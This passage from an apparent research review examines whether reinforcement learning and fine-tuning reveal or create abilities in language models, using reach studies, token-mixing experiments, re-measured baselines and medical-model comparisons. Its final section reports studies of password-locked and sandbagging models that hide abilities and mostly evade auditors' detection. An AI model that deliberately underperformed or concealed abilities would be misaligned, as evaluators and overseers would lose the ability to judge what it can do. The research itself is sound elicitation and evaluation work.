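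A problem can easily count as new when the base model gets only eight attempts. If RL raised the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 60%, as in the earlier elicitation example, the base model would usually fail all eight and the improvement would count towards reach. Yang tested how many of these apparent discoveries were real. The base model received 56 more attempts at 121 problems that only the RL model had solved, and it solved 87. Of the remaining 34, the RL model's advantage disappeared on 22 when both models tried again, and on nine it concerned only the form of the answer. The other three were real differences, all in physics. Yang also read through 23 other cases, without extra attempts, and found two more. In total, 5 of the 144 apparent discoveries were real, and reach was strikingly small even though the eight-attempt definition is so lenient.

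But other parts of the definition make reach smaller. Reach is a net figure, so an RL model that learned to solve 20 new problems but lost the ability to solve 20 equally valuable old ones would have a reach of zero. Gains and losses like these may have occurred in physics, where the RL models failed to solve 17% of the problems that their base models solved, and the base models failed to solve 15% of those that the RL models solved. Much of this mismatch is due to chance, but the net figure can't show whether all of it is.

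The definition also excludes any problem on which the base model left even one of its eight attempts unfinished. Yang estimates that problems the base model never solved, but did not always finish, account for about a tenth of the gain for most models and about a third for models whose base often ran out of tokens. Even with 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of these problems that the RL models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise the reach of ProRL v2, a model trained by RL for an unusually long time, to 6.7 points. But on nearly all of the problems of this kind that Yang examined, the base model had written the deciding step in one of its attempts.

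The choice of problems also matters. The main physics set contains only problems that another 8-billion-weight model could sometimes solve, which leaves little room for discoveries. On a harder set without this filter, the highest reach was 1.8 points, and on recent competition problems it was 2.1. These numbers are small on a 100-point scale, but the average gain on the main physics set was only 4.6 points. Yang's result therefore supports the view that reinforcement learning "rarely" leads to discoveries, as the study's subtitle puts it, but not that it never does.

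### Borrowing the RL model's words

Zhang and colleagues looked for where in a solution the RL model does better, which a count of solved problems doesn't show. They had the base model write solutions and let the RL model intervene. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. RL had raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

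At every step, the software compares the two models' most probable next tokens, given the text so far. If they match, it samples the next token from the base model as usual. If they differ, it inserts the RL model's choice. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average answer. Inserting the RL model's choices there raised pass@1 to 18.44%, which recovers 90.5% of the RL gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 86% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the LLaMA family.

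All of these mixed answers began with the word "Alright", because the RL model nearly always opens that way. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest itself. Pass@1 rose to 13.23%, a rise equal to 35% of the gain from RL, though the word has no mathematical content. It probably leads the model to continue in a style of careful problem solving from its pretraining data. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. Forcing the slightly longer opening "Alright, I" gave a pass@1 of only 11.61%.

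They also tried to imitate the RL model with a fixed rule. The RL model writes "Wait" before checking its work about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. They forced the base model to write "Wait" wherever it started a new heading after a formula, which cut pass@1 to 4.48%. In successful mixed answers to problems that the base model had always failed, pause words and similar tokens made up less than 3% of the inserted tokens, and three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. The inserted tokens help because the RL model chooses them to suit the solution in progress, which a fixed rule does not do.

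In another test, Zhang and colleagues examined whether RL had merely made the base model less random. Without further training, they sampled from the base model in a way that favours answers it already gives high probability. This recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain on MATH-500. On the AIME it gave no consistent improvement, so greater concentration on likely answers can't account for the gain there. Other researchers have raised scores even with rewards unrelated to correctness, which is another reason to examine what a gain consists of.

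### Why the shares are not causes

Zhang and colleagues measured the two effects in sequence. They added the opening first, which recovered 35% of the gain, and then measured what the later replacements contributed to answers that already began with "Alright". Those replacements added the remaining 56 points of the recovered 90.5%. If the later replacements had been tested first, without the opening, the split might have been different.

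Recovery shares measured separately need not sum to 100%. Suppose a solution requires two independent choices and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, so it succeeds 9% of the time. Correcting either choice alone raises this to 30%, and correcting both raises it to 100%. Each correction alone therefore recovers 23% of the gain, and the shares sum to 46%. If instead either choice were enough for success, the base model would succeed 51% of the time, each correction alone would recover the whole gain, and the shares would sum to 200%.

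The experiment contains such an overlap. In one test, the base model began with "Alright" and then, wherever the two models disagreed, wrote its own most probable token instead of drawing one at random. This raised pass@1 to 14.74%, recovering 51% of the RL gain. That 51% and the 90.5% from the RL model's tokens add up to more than 100% because both procedures include the same opening and remove randomness at the same places.

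The inserted tokens can change far more than 4% of an answer, because the base model continues from the text that includes them. The base model's own answers averaged 3,248 tokens, while the mixed answers averaged 6,217, almost as many as the RL model's 6,504. Choosing the tokens also requires running the whole RL model at every step to find the few places where it would choose a different token from the base model. The experiment shows that these choices are enough to produce most of the gain on these problems. It does not show that RL changed only 4% of what the model does, or that the inserted words would help in another text.

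The mixed answers add some evidence to the dispute about many attempts. At 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the RL model 61.4% and the mixture of the two 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The mixture also scored highest in a test with a model twice as large. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the base model can use the RL model's useful choices and still produce more varied answers than the RL model, so the RL model's own pass@256 does not fully measure the value of those choices. They do not claim that the RL model's lower variety causes the difference. However, the mixture runs both models for every token, so it used about twice as much computation per attempt.

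### Larger models and longer tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and most of it from mathematics. The available comparisons do not clearly show whether larger models gain more or less from RL. Bansal and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 4-billion-weight model, which scored higher than the 1-billion-weight model throughout but did not gain more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased its gain from RL much more than using the larger model did. Pretraining data may therefore matter more than size, at least in this range.

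In Yang's study, four of the five models with 7 billion weights or more had a reach on physics of 0.9 to 1.3 points, higher than any smaller model. Part of this difference came from the checking program, which rejected correct answers in unusual forms more often when larger models wrote them. Under a more lenient judge, the reach of the 32-billion-weight model fell from 1.3 points to 0.4. Longer training might also produce more discoveries. ProRL v2 accounted for two of the five real differences in physics, but training length hardly predicted reach across the models for which it was published.

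Some evidence suggests that gains in one subject can carry over to others. The 20 models had trained almost entirely on mathematics. In nearly every case where developers gave the mix, physics made up at most about 1% of the training problems. The models' physics scores still rose, mainly because the models became more reliable. A small experiment by Yang suggests that such transfer has limits. Training an 8-billion-weight model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not improve its results on 293 other hard problems.

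The conclusion from competition problems might not hold for long agent tasks. An agent can run out of turns as well as tokens, so finishing in time may account for even more of a gain under a strict limit. The RL version of SWE-Master, the software-repair agent, kept its lead at higher turn limits, so its gain probably didn't come only from finishing sooner. The overall scores don't show how much of the gain came from solving tasks more reliably and how much came from solving tasks the starting model could not.

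On long tasks, the difference between reliability and new ability may also matter much less in practice. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task in about 0.08% of its runs and has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 runs. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes 36% of its runs. A tester who gave both models 256 runs would probably see only the RL model succeed, although the base model could already perform every step. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the contrast would usually be less extreme.

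## Published fine-tuning gains checked against better baselines

Researchers often measure a fine-tuned model more carefully than its base model. If they underestimate the base model, some of the ability that training appears to add was already there.

### Faults that lower the base model's score

Suppose a base model solves 64 of 100 problems but writes 15 of those answers in a format the checking program can't read, so it scores 49%. If training teaches the model only the expected format, its score rises to 64%, and the researchers report a gain of 15 points. A better prompt or a more tolerant checking program would have given the same result without training.

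Such errors tend to favour the trained model. During RL, a program can reward an answer only after finding it in the model's text, so training corrects formatting failures as well as mathematical ones. A model that has only been pretrained has not had its formatting corrected in this way.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured how much test settings alone can change a score. They ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. On AIME 2024, running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points. A short output limit lowered scores by cutting models off before they answered.

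Prompt format also affected scores. Instruction-tuned models did worse without the chat template, the fixed markers placed around a question in their training data, whereas pretrained-only Qwen2.5-Math models may do better without one. Tu and colleagues also describe a recurring pattern in which papers give RL models many attempts per problem and their base models only one or five.

### The starting scores in seven papers

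In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared RL papers, several of which reported surprising results, such as gains from random rewards or from a single training problem. They compared the score each paper reported for its base model before training with a reference score, taken from the developer's official release or from Hochlehnert and colleagues' standard evaluation. They did not rerun the models. In most of the papers, the starting score was so far below the reference score that the true gain was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below its base model's reference score.

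One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model whose pretraining had focused on mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Some of these had little or nothing to do with correctness. The paper reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.3%, and two other research teams reported 63.6% and 64.8%. The two other teams' results matter because Prabhu is also one of Hochlehnert's co-authors.

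| What training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The base model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| The right answer to one problem | 75.4% | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random responses | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer placed in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

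Random rewards appear to give 74% of the gain from rewarding right answers when measured from the lower starting score, but they give 46% when measured from the higher one. The gain from rewarding any boxed answer disappears with the higher score, as one would expect if that reward mainly taught the model to format its answers properly.

### Whether a better test would also lift the trained model

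The last column of the table combines two test setups, because the base score comes from Hochlehnert and colleagues and the trained scores come from Shao and colleagues. A reader of the seven-paper analysis raised this problem. A better setup might add 15 points to every model's score, in which case the original gains would stand, or it might help only the untrained model. Only testing both models in the same setup could show which is true.

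Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be the ideal test, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers' trained models had not been released. They mainly argued that if changing the test settings can raise accuracy, a higher score after RL does not show that RL improved the model's reasoning. The reader accepted this and concluded that the papers contained too little evidence to be confident in their claims, which is a weaker criticism than calling the claims false.

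Hochlehnert and colleagues' results indirectly suggest that the better setup mainly helps the base model. They tested three other RL models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the same setup they used for the base model. These scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%, close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues reported after training on correct answers. If the better setup added 15 points to every model, Shao and colleagues' model would score about 93%, which is unlikely because it is ten points above the developer's own instruction-tuned version.

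RL with correct answers therefore probably adds about 12 to 15 points to this model on MATH-500, roughly half of the published 29. The evidence for random rewards is weaker because none of the three comparison models was trained with them, so the 6.5 points in the table are only a rough estimate.

### How a random reward can help

Prompts alone can produce much of the improvement. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points by putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt. That brought it to about 69%, close to the 70.8% reached by training with random rewards. A sentence asking the model to use Python added 15.0 points. The team reports that its RL results hold across several prompts, but the size of a gain can still depend on the prompt.

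The Python request works because Qwen2.5-Math-7B picked up a habit in pretraining of writing code as part of its reasoning, even though nothing runs the code. Before training, 65% of its answers on MATH-500 contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%, for an overall score of 49.4%. After training, even with random rewards, about 90% or more of the answers contained code. If the two success rates had stayed the same, an increase to 90% would have raised the overall score to 57.6%, which accounts for only about 8 of the 21 points gained with random rewards. The rest must have another cause, such as better formatting or better work within each kind of answer.

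Random rewards favour good and bad answers equally, but their effects need not cancel out under GRPO, the RL method used here. GRPO stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability passes a limit, such as 1.2 times its earlier value. This restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, while a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because no probability can exceed 1.

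The later version of *Spurious Rewards*, presented at ICML in 2026, attributes the gains from random rewards to a bias of this kind, which can strengthen behaviours the model already has. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a simple problem with two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option that the base model was already more likely to choose, while an older RL method, REINFORCE, behaved as expected. Strengthening an existing behaviour raises the score only if that behaviour is useful, which helps explain why rewards unrelated to correctness rarely helped the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues also tested.

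### When the surprising results hold

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes a different explanation, that Qwen models had seen the test problems during pretraining. Some of Shao and colleagues' results fit this. On AIME 2024, rewarding answers at random and rewarding wrong answers each added 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, the methods that didn't reward right answers specifically changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

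Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this explanation in *Mirage or Method?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 21.2% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 3.8%. Neither model could do this for any problem in Operation, a set of logic tasks. Random rewards still raised Qwen's score on Operation by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8, so leaked test problems can't be the whole explanation.

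Wu and colleagues argue that weak or random rewards work when the model is already good at the task, which they judge by whether it finds the right answer in several attempts. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B include two more sets of logic problems, SynLogic and BBH:

| Score, % | MATH-500 | Operation | SynLogic | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 45.2 |
| Right answers rewarded | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 |
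| Random rewards | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 32.7 |
| One selected training problem | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 39.9 |

The starting score on MATH-500 looks too low here as well. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 64.6%, while Wu and colleagues got only 54.2% even when they took the most common of 16 answers. Compared with 64.6%, training on one problem added almost nothing, random rewards lowered the score by 7 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by about 6. These comparisons also mix two setups, so they show that the gains are uncertain but can't establish their true size.

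This weakens the explanation based on existing skill. A model that can solve a problem but often formats its answer incorrectly will score low on one attempt and much higher on several. Wu and colleagues would count it as already good at the task, and even a poor reward might improve its formatting. Their explanation therefore predicts much the same result as an under-measured baseline would. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which attributes the gains to memorised shortcuts, has a similar difficulty. It counts a problem as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards, but corrected formatting would produce the same change.

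Comparisons between the trained models are more reliable because those models share a starting point and a test setup. Rewarding correct answers beat random rewards by 13.5 points on MATH-500 and by 32.4 on SynLogic. Better formatting is unlikely to explain the SynLogic difference, since neither random rewards nor a separate reward for correct formatting came close to the score achieved by rewarding correct answers. Accurate rewards therefore matter most on tasks the model could hardly do before training.

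### Gains smaller than the noise

Even when the baseline is measured correctly, a gain on a small test can be due to chance. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points when they changed only the random seed, which determines the random choices in the model's answers. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

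They then retested published models on the same hardware and software, with temperature and similar settings tuned separately for each model. One group of RL models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions:

| Score, % | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Three Open-RS models | 28.9 to 31.3 | 21.3 to 24.7 | 84.1 to 85.1 |
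| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly and consistently across benchmarks.

The results for some of the others are less certain. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no significant improvement for STILL-3, although it led by 6 points on AIME 2024. With ten runs averaged, the standard error of this difference from random seeds is about 2.3 points, so seeds alone probably don't explain it. But the test has only 30 problems, which adds uncertainty, and the lead was only 1.7 points on AIME 2025. STILL-3's developers had reported 39.3% on AIME 2024, while Tu and colleagues measured about 31.5% in their own standardised test. The two careful evaluations, by Hochlehnert and colleagues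 and by Tu and colleagues, differed by about one problem.

The three RL models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved more clearly, but not on every test. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 but lost about 1 on AIME 2025. Oat-Zero gained 7 points on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the training or the choices made during development suited familiar tests better than new ones. But Open Reasoner Zero, an RL model trained from Qwen2.5-7B, improved on both tests, from 3.3% to 19.7% on AIME 2024 and from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025.

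### Medical models and their own base models

Similar problems affect models adapted to a profession such as medicine. Developers often train a general model further on medical articles, guidelines or exam questions. They may then compare the result with a model other than the one they started from, or use a prompt that suits the medical version. Of the publications that introduced nine such model families, three did not compare the medical model with its base model, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

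In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models with their base models, choosing the prompt for each model separately. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The difference was not significant in the remaining 49.8%.

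Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, extended the comparison to ten language models with 7 to 70 billion weights and added questions about real clinical notes. For most tests with solved examples, they tried 11 prompt formats with each of 10 sets of examples and kept the combination that scored best for each model on questions outside the final test. Where a developer had recommended a format, they used that format and varied only the examples. They also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for a test, then gave them that test.

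| Share of comparisons, % | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning both | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning both | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

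After further fine-tuning, the medical models answered knowledge questions more accurately, but by only 1.6 points on average. On clinical notes, nearly all comparisons were ties. Some of the test sets were small, so a tie does not prove that two models are equally good.

Jeong and colleagues also showed that ordinary testing choices could have made the medical models look much better. They chose the prompt to suit only the medical model, used it for both models, and counted every difference in score as a win or a loss. On tests of medical knowledge with no examples in the prompt, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2%.

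The choice of prompt alone reversed the result for Clinical-Camel-70B. When each model used its own best prompt, with three solved examples, Clinical-Camel never beat its base model on medical knowledge and lost 36.4% of comparisons. When both models used Clinical-Camel's best prompt, it won 54.5% and lost none. Apart from the solved examples, the two models' best prompts in one of these tests differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer".

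A poor measurement can also hide what training added. Jeong and colleagues repeated the tests but restricted each model to the permitted answer choices. On medical knowledge questions asked without examples, the medical models' share of losses fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and their share of wins rose to 16.9%. They now won slightly more often than they lost, so their overall deficit on these questions had come from how they answered rather than from which answer they favoured.

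### Losses on tasks outside the target

Training for one kind of task can make a model worse at another, even within the same profession. With three examples in the prompt, OpenBioLLM-70B beat its base model on 4 of 13 sets of medical knowledge questions and tied on the rest, but lost on all three sets of clinical notes. BioMistral-7B beat its base model on 6 of the 13 knowledge sets and tied on the rest, but lost on two of the three sets of clinical notes. BioMistral's developers had trained it on published medical articles, which differ greatly from clinical notes in their abbreviations, grammar and layout. A buyer who saw only the results on knowledge questions could choose a model that is worse than its base model at reading clinical notes.

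The experiments with weak rewards also show losses. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles with random rewards, which raised its Operation score by 26.4 points but lowered its BBH score by 12.5. Training on a single puzzle raised the Operation score by 42.0 points and lowered the BBH score by 5.3. When they rewarded correct answers on the full set of puzzles, the model improved on all eight sets of logic problems, so RL does not inevitably cause these losses.

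A newer version of a fine-tuned model can also score lower on older tests. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation, the AIME 2024 score rose from 30.5% for OpenThinker to 53.0% for OpenThinker2. But the score fell from 88.3% to 81.6% on MATH-500, and from 55.6% to 46.9% on another set of olympiad problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the choice of training data favoured some benchmarks over others.

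Measuring only accuracy can miss that a model has become worse at judging its own answers. Tu and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. On factual questions, the gap grew from 0.598 to 0.692 after a 14-billion-weight Qwen model learned to reason from worked solutions. By contrast, among the much larger DeepSeek models, the gap was smaller for DeepSeek-R1 (0.317) than for DeepSeek-V3 (0.496).

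A baseline score that is too low can hide losses like these. Suppose a base model can solve 70% of a set of tasks that the training doesn't target, but a formatting problem lowers its measured score to 55%. If training fixes the formatting but reduces the model's real success rate to 60%, the measured score rises by 5 points even though the model has become 10 points worse. Checking for side effects therefore requires measuring the base model as carefully on the other tasks as on the target task.

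## Tests on models whose hidden ability is known

A better prompt or a fairer checking program can show that a base model's score was too low, but not that the new score is the best the model can do. If careful testing raised a score from 49% to 64%, an untried prompt or a little training might still raise it to 75%. In an ordinary test, nobody knows the model's true best performance, so the tester can't tell how much of it an elicitation method has reached.

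Several teams avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability it has already demonstrated, then trying to recover the ability with the methods they want to compare. They measure how much of the gap between the model's reduced and full performance each method closes.

### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design. A password-locked model performs well only when its prompt contains a particular password. The team trained a model on practice problems to imitate a strong model's answers when the password appeared before and after the problem, and a much weaker model's answers when it was missing.

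The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the team replaced it with a different sentence so that the model would respond to the exact password rather than to any added text.

For programming, the strong model was a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek coding model fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions, and the weak model was Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion weights. The locked model started from the same DeepSeek model as the strong one, so it had the capacity for the hidden ability. The other tasks were competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

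Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must have revealed an ability that was already there. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred examples. Its multiple-choice answers are single letters, which carry less information than full solutions and are easier to memorise.

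Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also recovered the hidden ability in the others, often even when each branch had its own password. On MMLU, the result varied by subject.

### Where recovery stopped short

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but below their own full performance, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The Llama-7B result makes a low score in such a test weaker evidence that a model lacks those abilities.

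Even fine-tuning on correct demonstrations sometimes failed to recover the full ability. The strong model for explaining bugs had learned from comparisons between better and worse explanations. Fine-tuning the locked model on reference explanations never brought it to the same level, but fine-tuning it on the strong model's own explanations did. A good way of doing the task may therefore be hard for a particular model to imitate, and an outside tester would not normally have examples of the model's own best work.

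RL needs no demonstrations. In one version, expert iteration, the team had the locked model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and bug explanations when the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start from. It recovered much less on mathematics, where Pythia-1B performs very poorly.

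The way expert iteration fills its training set helps explain this. If the locked model is right 10% of the time, 640 attempts give about 64 correct answers, enough to fill all 64 places in the training set. If it is right 1% of the time, they give about six, and wrong answers fill the other 58 places. GRPO has a similar difficulty with problems that a model almost never solves. A short round of fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations before RL helped considerably.

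In a control experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers, which were no better than what the locked models already produced. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so some of the recovery may occur simply because training disturbs the lock. The effect was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations.

To test whether a lock added by fine-tuning is unusually easy to remove, the researchers also trained small models from scratch on a toy task of applying a sequence of simple functions to numbers. Models that learned the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it later, but the number was still small.

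### Prompting compared with training

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering (altering a model's internal activity while it runs) on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. The team reinforced the password lock with circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts the internal activity behind a chosen kind of output. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that, on programming tasks, the resulting model's hidden ability stayed locked under prompting but not under fine-tuning. This is probably because fine-tuning can change the weights that cause the disruption, while prompting cannot. A program is also much longer than a multiple-choice answer, so the disruption has more chances to spoil it.

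Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the test more realistic in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by not telling the testers which models were hiding something. ("Sandbagging" means concealing an ability, usually during a test.) One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Two did badly on some tests unless they received a password. The other three hid no abilities, but were given odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the testers.

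A second team then spent 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly suspected all three honest ones. In the next phase, the team could also fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of the two models that were hiding their ability.

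Even so, the team classified only two of the five correctly, because the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models. A higher score after training is therefore poor evidence that a model was hiding its ability. Earlier tests may have failed to elicit an honest model's full ability, or the demonstration may have taught it something about the task.

Training on other tasks did not help, which seems to contradict the finding that recovery spreads between subjects. The difference probably lies in the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from subjects in which the locked model was performing badly, so training could correct the poor performance. Taylor and colleagues used tasks that their models already attempted honestly, and a model can learn from such examples without changing how it behaves on other tasks. A tester who trains only on convenient tasks may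 see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the model has no hidden ability.

### Counting the trained parameters

Locked models let researchers test whether fine-tuning can reveal an ability they know is there. With an ordinary model, they can instead measure how much of the model must change to produce the gain. Fine-tuning often adjusts billions of weights. If changing only a few of them produces most of the gain, those changes can hold little new knowledge.

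*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained-only model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relation between the number of parameters trained and the gap recovered, across several task types and model families.

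If the number of parameters P is on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

R/(1 − R) = (P/P₅₀)^b

where R is the gap recovered, P₅₀ is the number of parameters that recovers half of it, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 has a b of about 0.64, and gives these values:

| Parameters trained | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
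|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap recovered | 19% | 50% | 81% | 95% | 99% |

Recovery along an S-shaped curve is gradual, with no sudden threshold, and each tenfold increase eventually adds less. The shape alone doesn't show whether training revealed an ability or created one, because learning something new can also follow this curve.

The study gives stronger evidence that fine-tuning reveals existing ability for the first half of the gap than for the rest, because training fewer parameters leaves less room to store new knowledge. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two lines of text. That is too little to store the facts needed for a science exam, so the model must already have contained most of the knowledge it used. But 10,000 parameters hold 20,000 bytes, enough for several pages of text, which could include some new facts or methods.

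The choice of endpoints also favours that view. Part of the gap may exist only because the pretrained-only model has trouble with answer formats. The reference is what ordinary fine-tuning achieved, so the 95% does not measure abilities that ordinary fine-tuning left hidden or what longer training might add.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to improve a model by training even fewer parameters. Each parameter scales a fixed pattern of changes to the weights, so training 13 parameters altered far more than 13 weights. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120.

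The starting score needs the same caution as other published baselines. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2%, a figure from another team's evaluation. Training 13 numbers on harder problems raised that score to 91.8%, a gain of only 3.6 points. Across six mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. Training 196 numbers achieved 87% of that gain. The 40.3% and 55.2% figures also came from the other team, so differences in test settings may have affected these shares.

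The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, training 13 parameters raised the GSM8K score only to 83%, and matching RL took 100 to 1,000 times as many. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a worked solution has to learn its wording along with the useful reasoning, whereas a reward indicates only which attempts succeeded. Needing many parameters can therefore mean that the training method was inefficient, even if the model already had the ability. They also mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make this ability unusually easy to reveal.

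### How much the model has to learn

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* offers a measure based on information instead of parameters. A model with a hidden ability and a model without the ability can score the same before training, and training can raise both to the same level. The model with the hidden ability should need much less information from the training data to reach that level.

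The method records the model's loss on each training example just before the model learns from it. The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a 50% probability costs one bit. Excess description length (EDL) adds up how far these losses exceed the trained model's average loss on new examples:

EDL = Σ (lossᵢ − final test loss)

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of one bit, and finish at 0.1 bits. The first model's loss stays at one bit for five examples and then drops to 0.1, so its EDL is 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its loss averages 0.45 bits above its final level and its EDL is 450 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to absorb 100 times as much information.

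*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, measured EDL across several model families and tasks, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and sometimes took only a single example. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. Whether fine-tuning mainly reveals an ability or teaches one therefore depends on the model and the task. EDL also depends on the training method, so two models can be compared fairly only if both use the same method.

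### From planted hiding to ordinary under-performance

Models with a planted lock differ from most models that under-perform by accident. An ordinary model may do badly because of an unsuitable prompt, a confusing answer format or a lack of practice with tools. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In such cases, no password triggers the better answers, and the conditions that do may be much more complicated.

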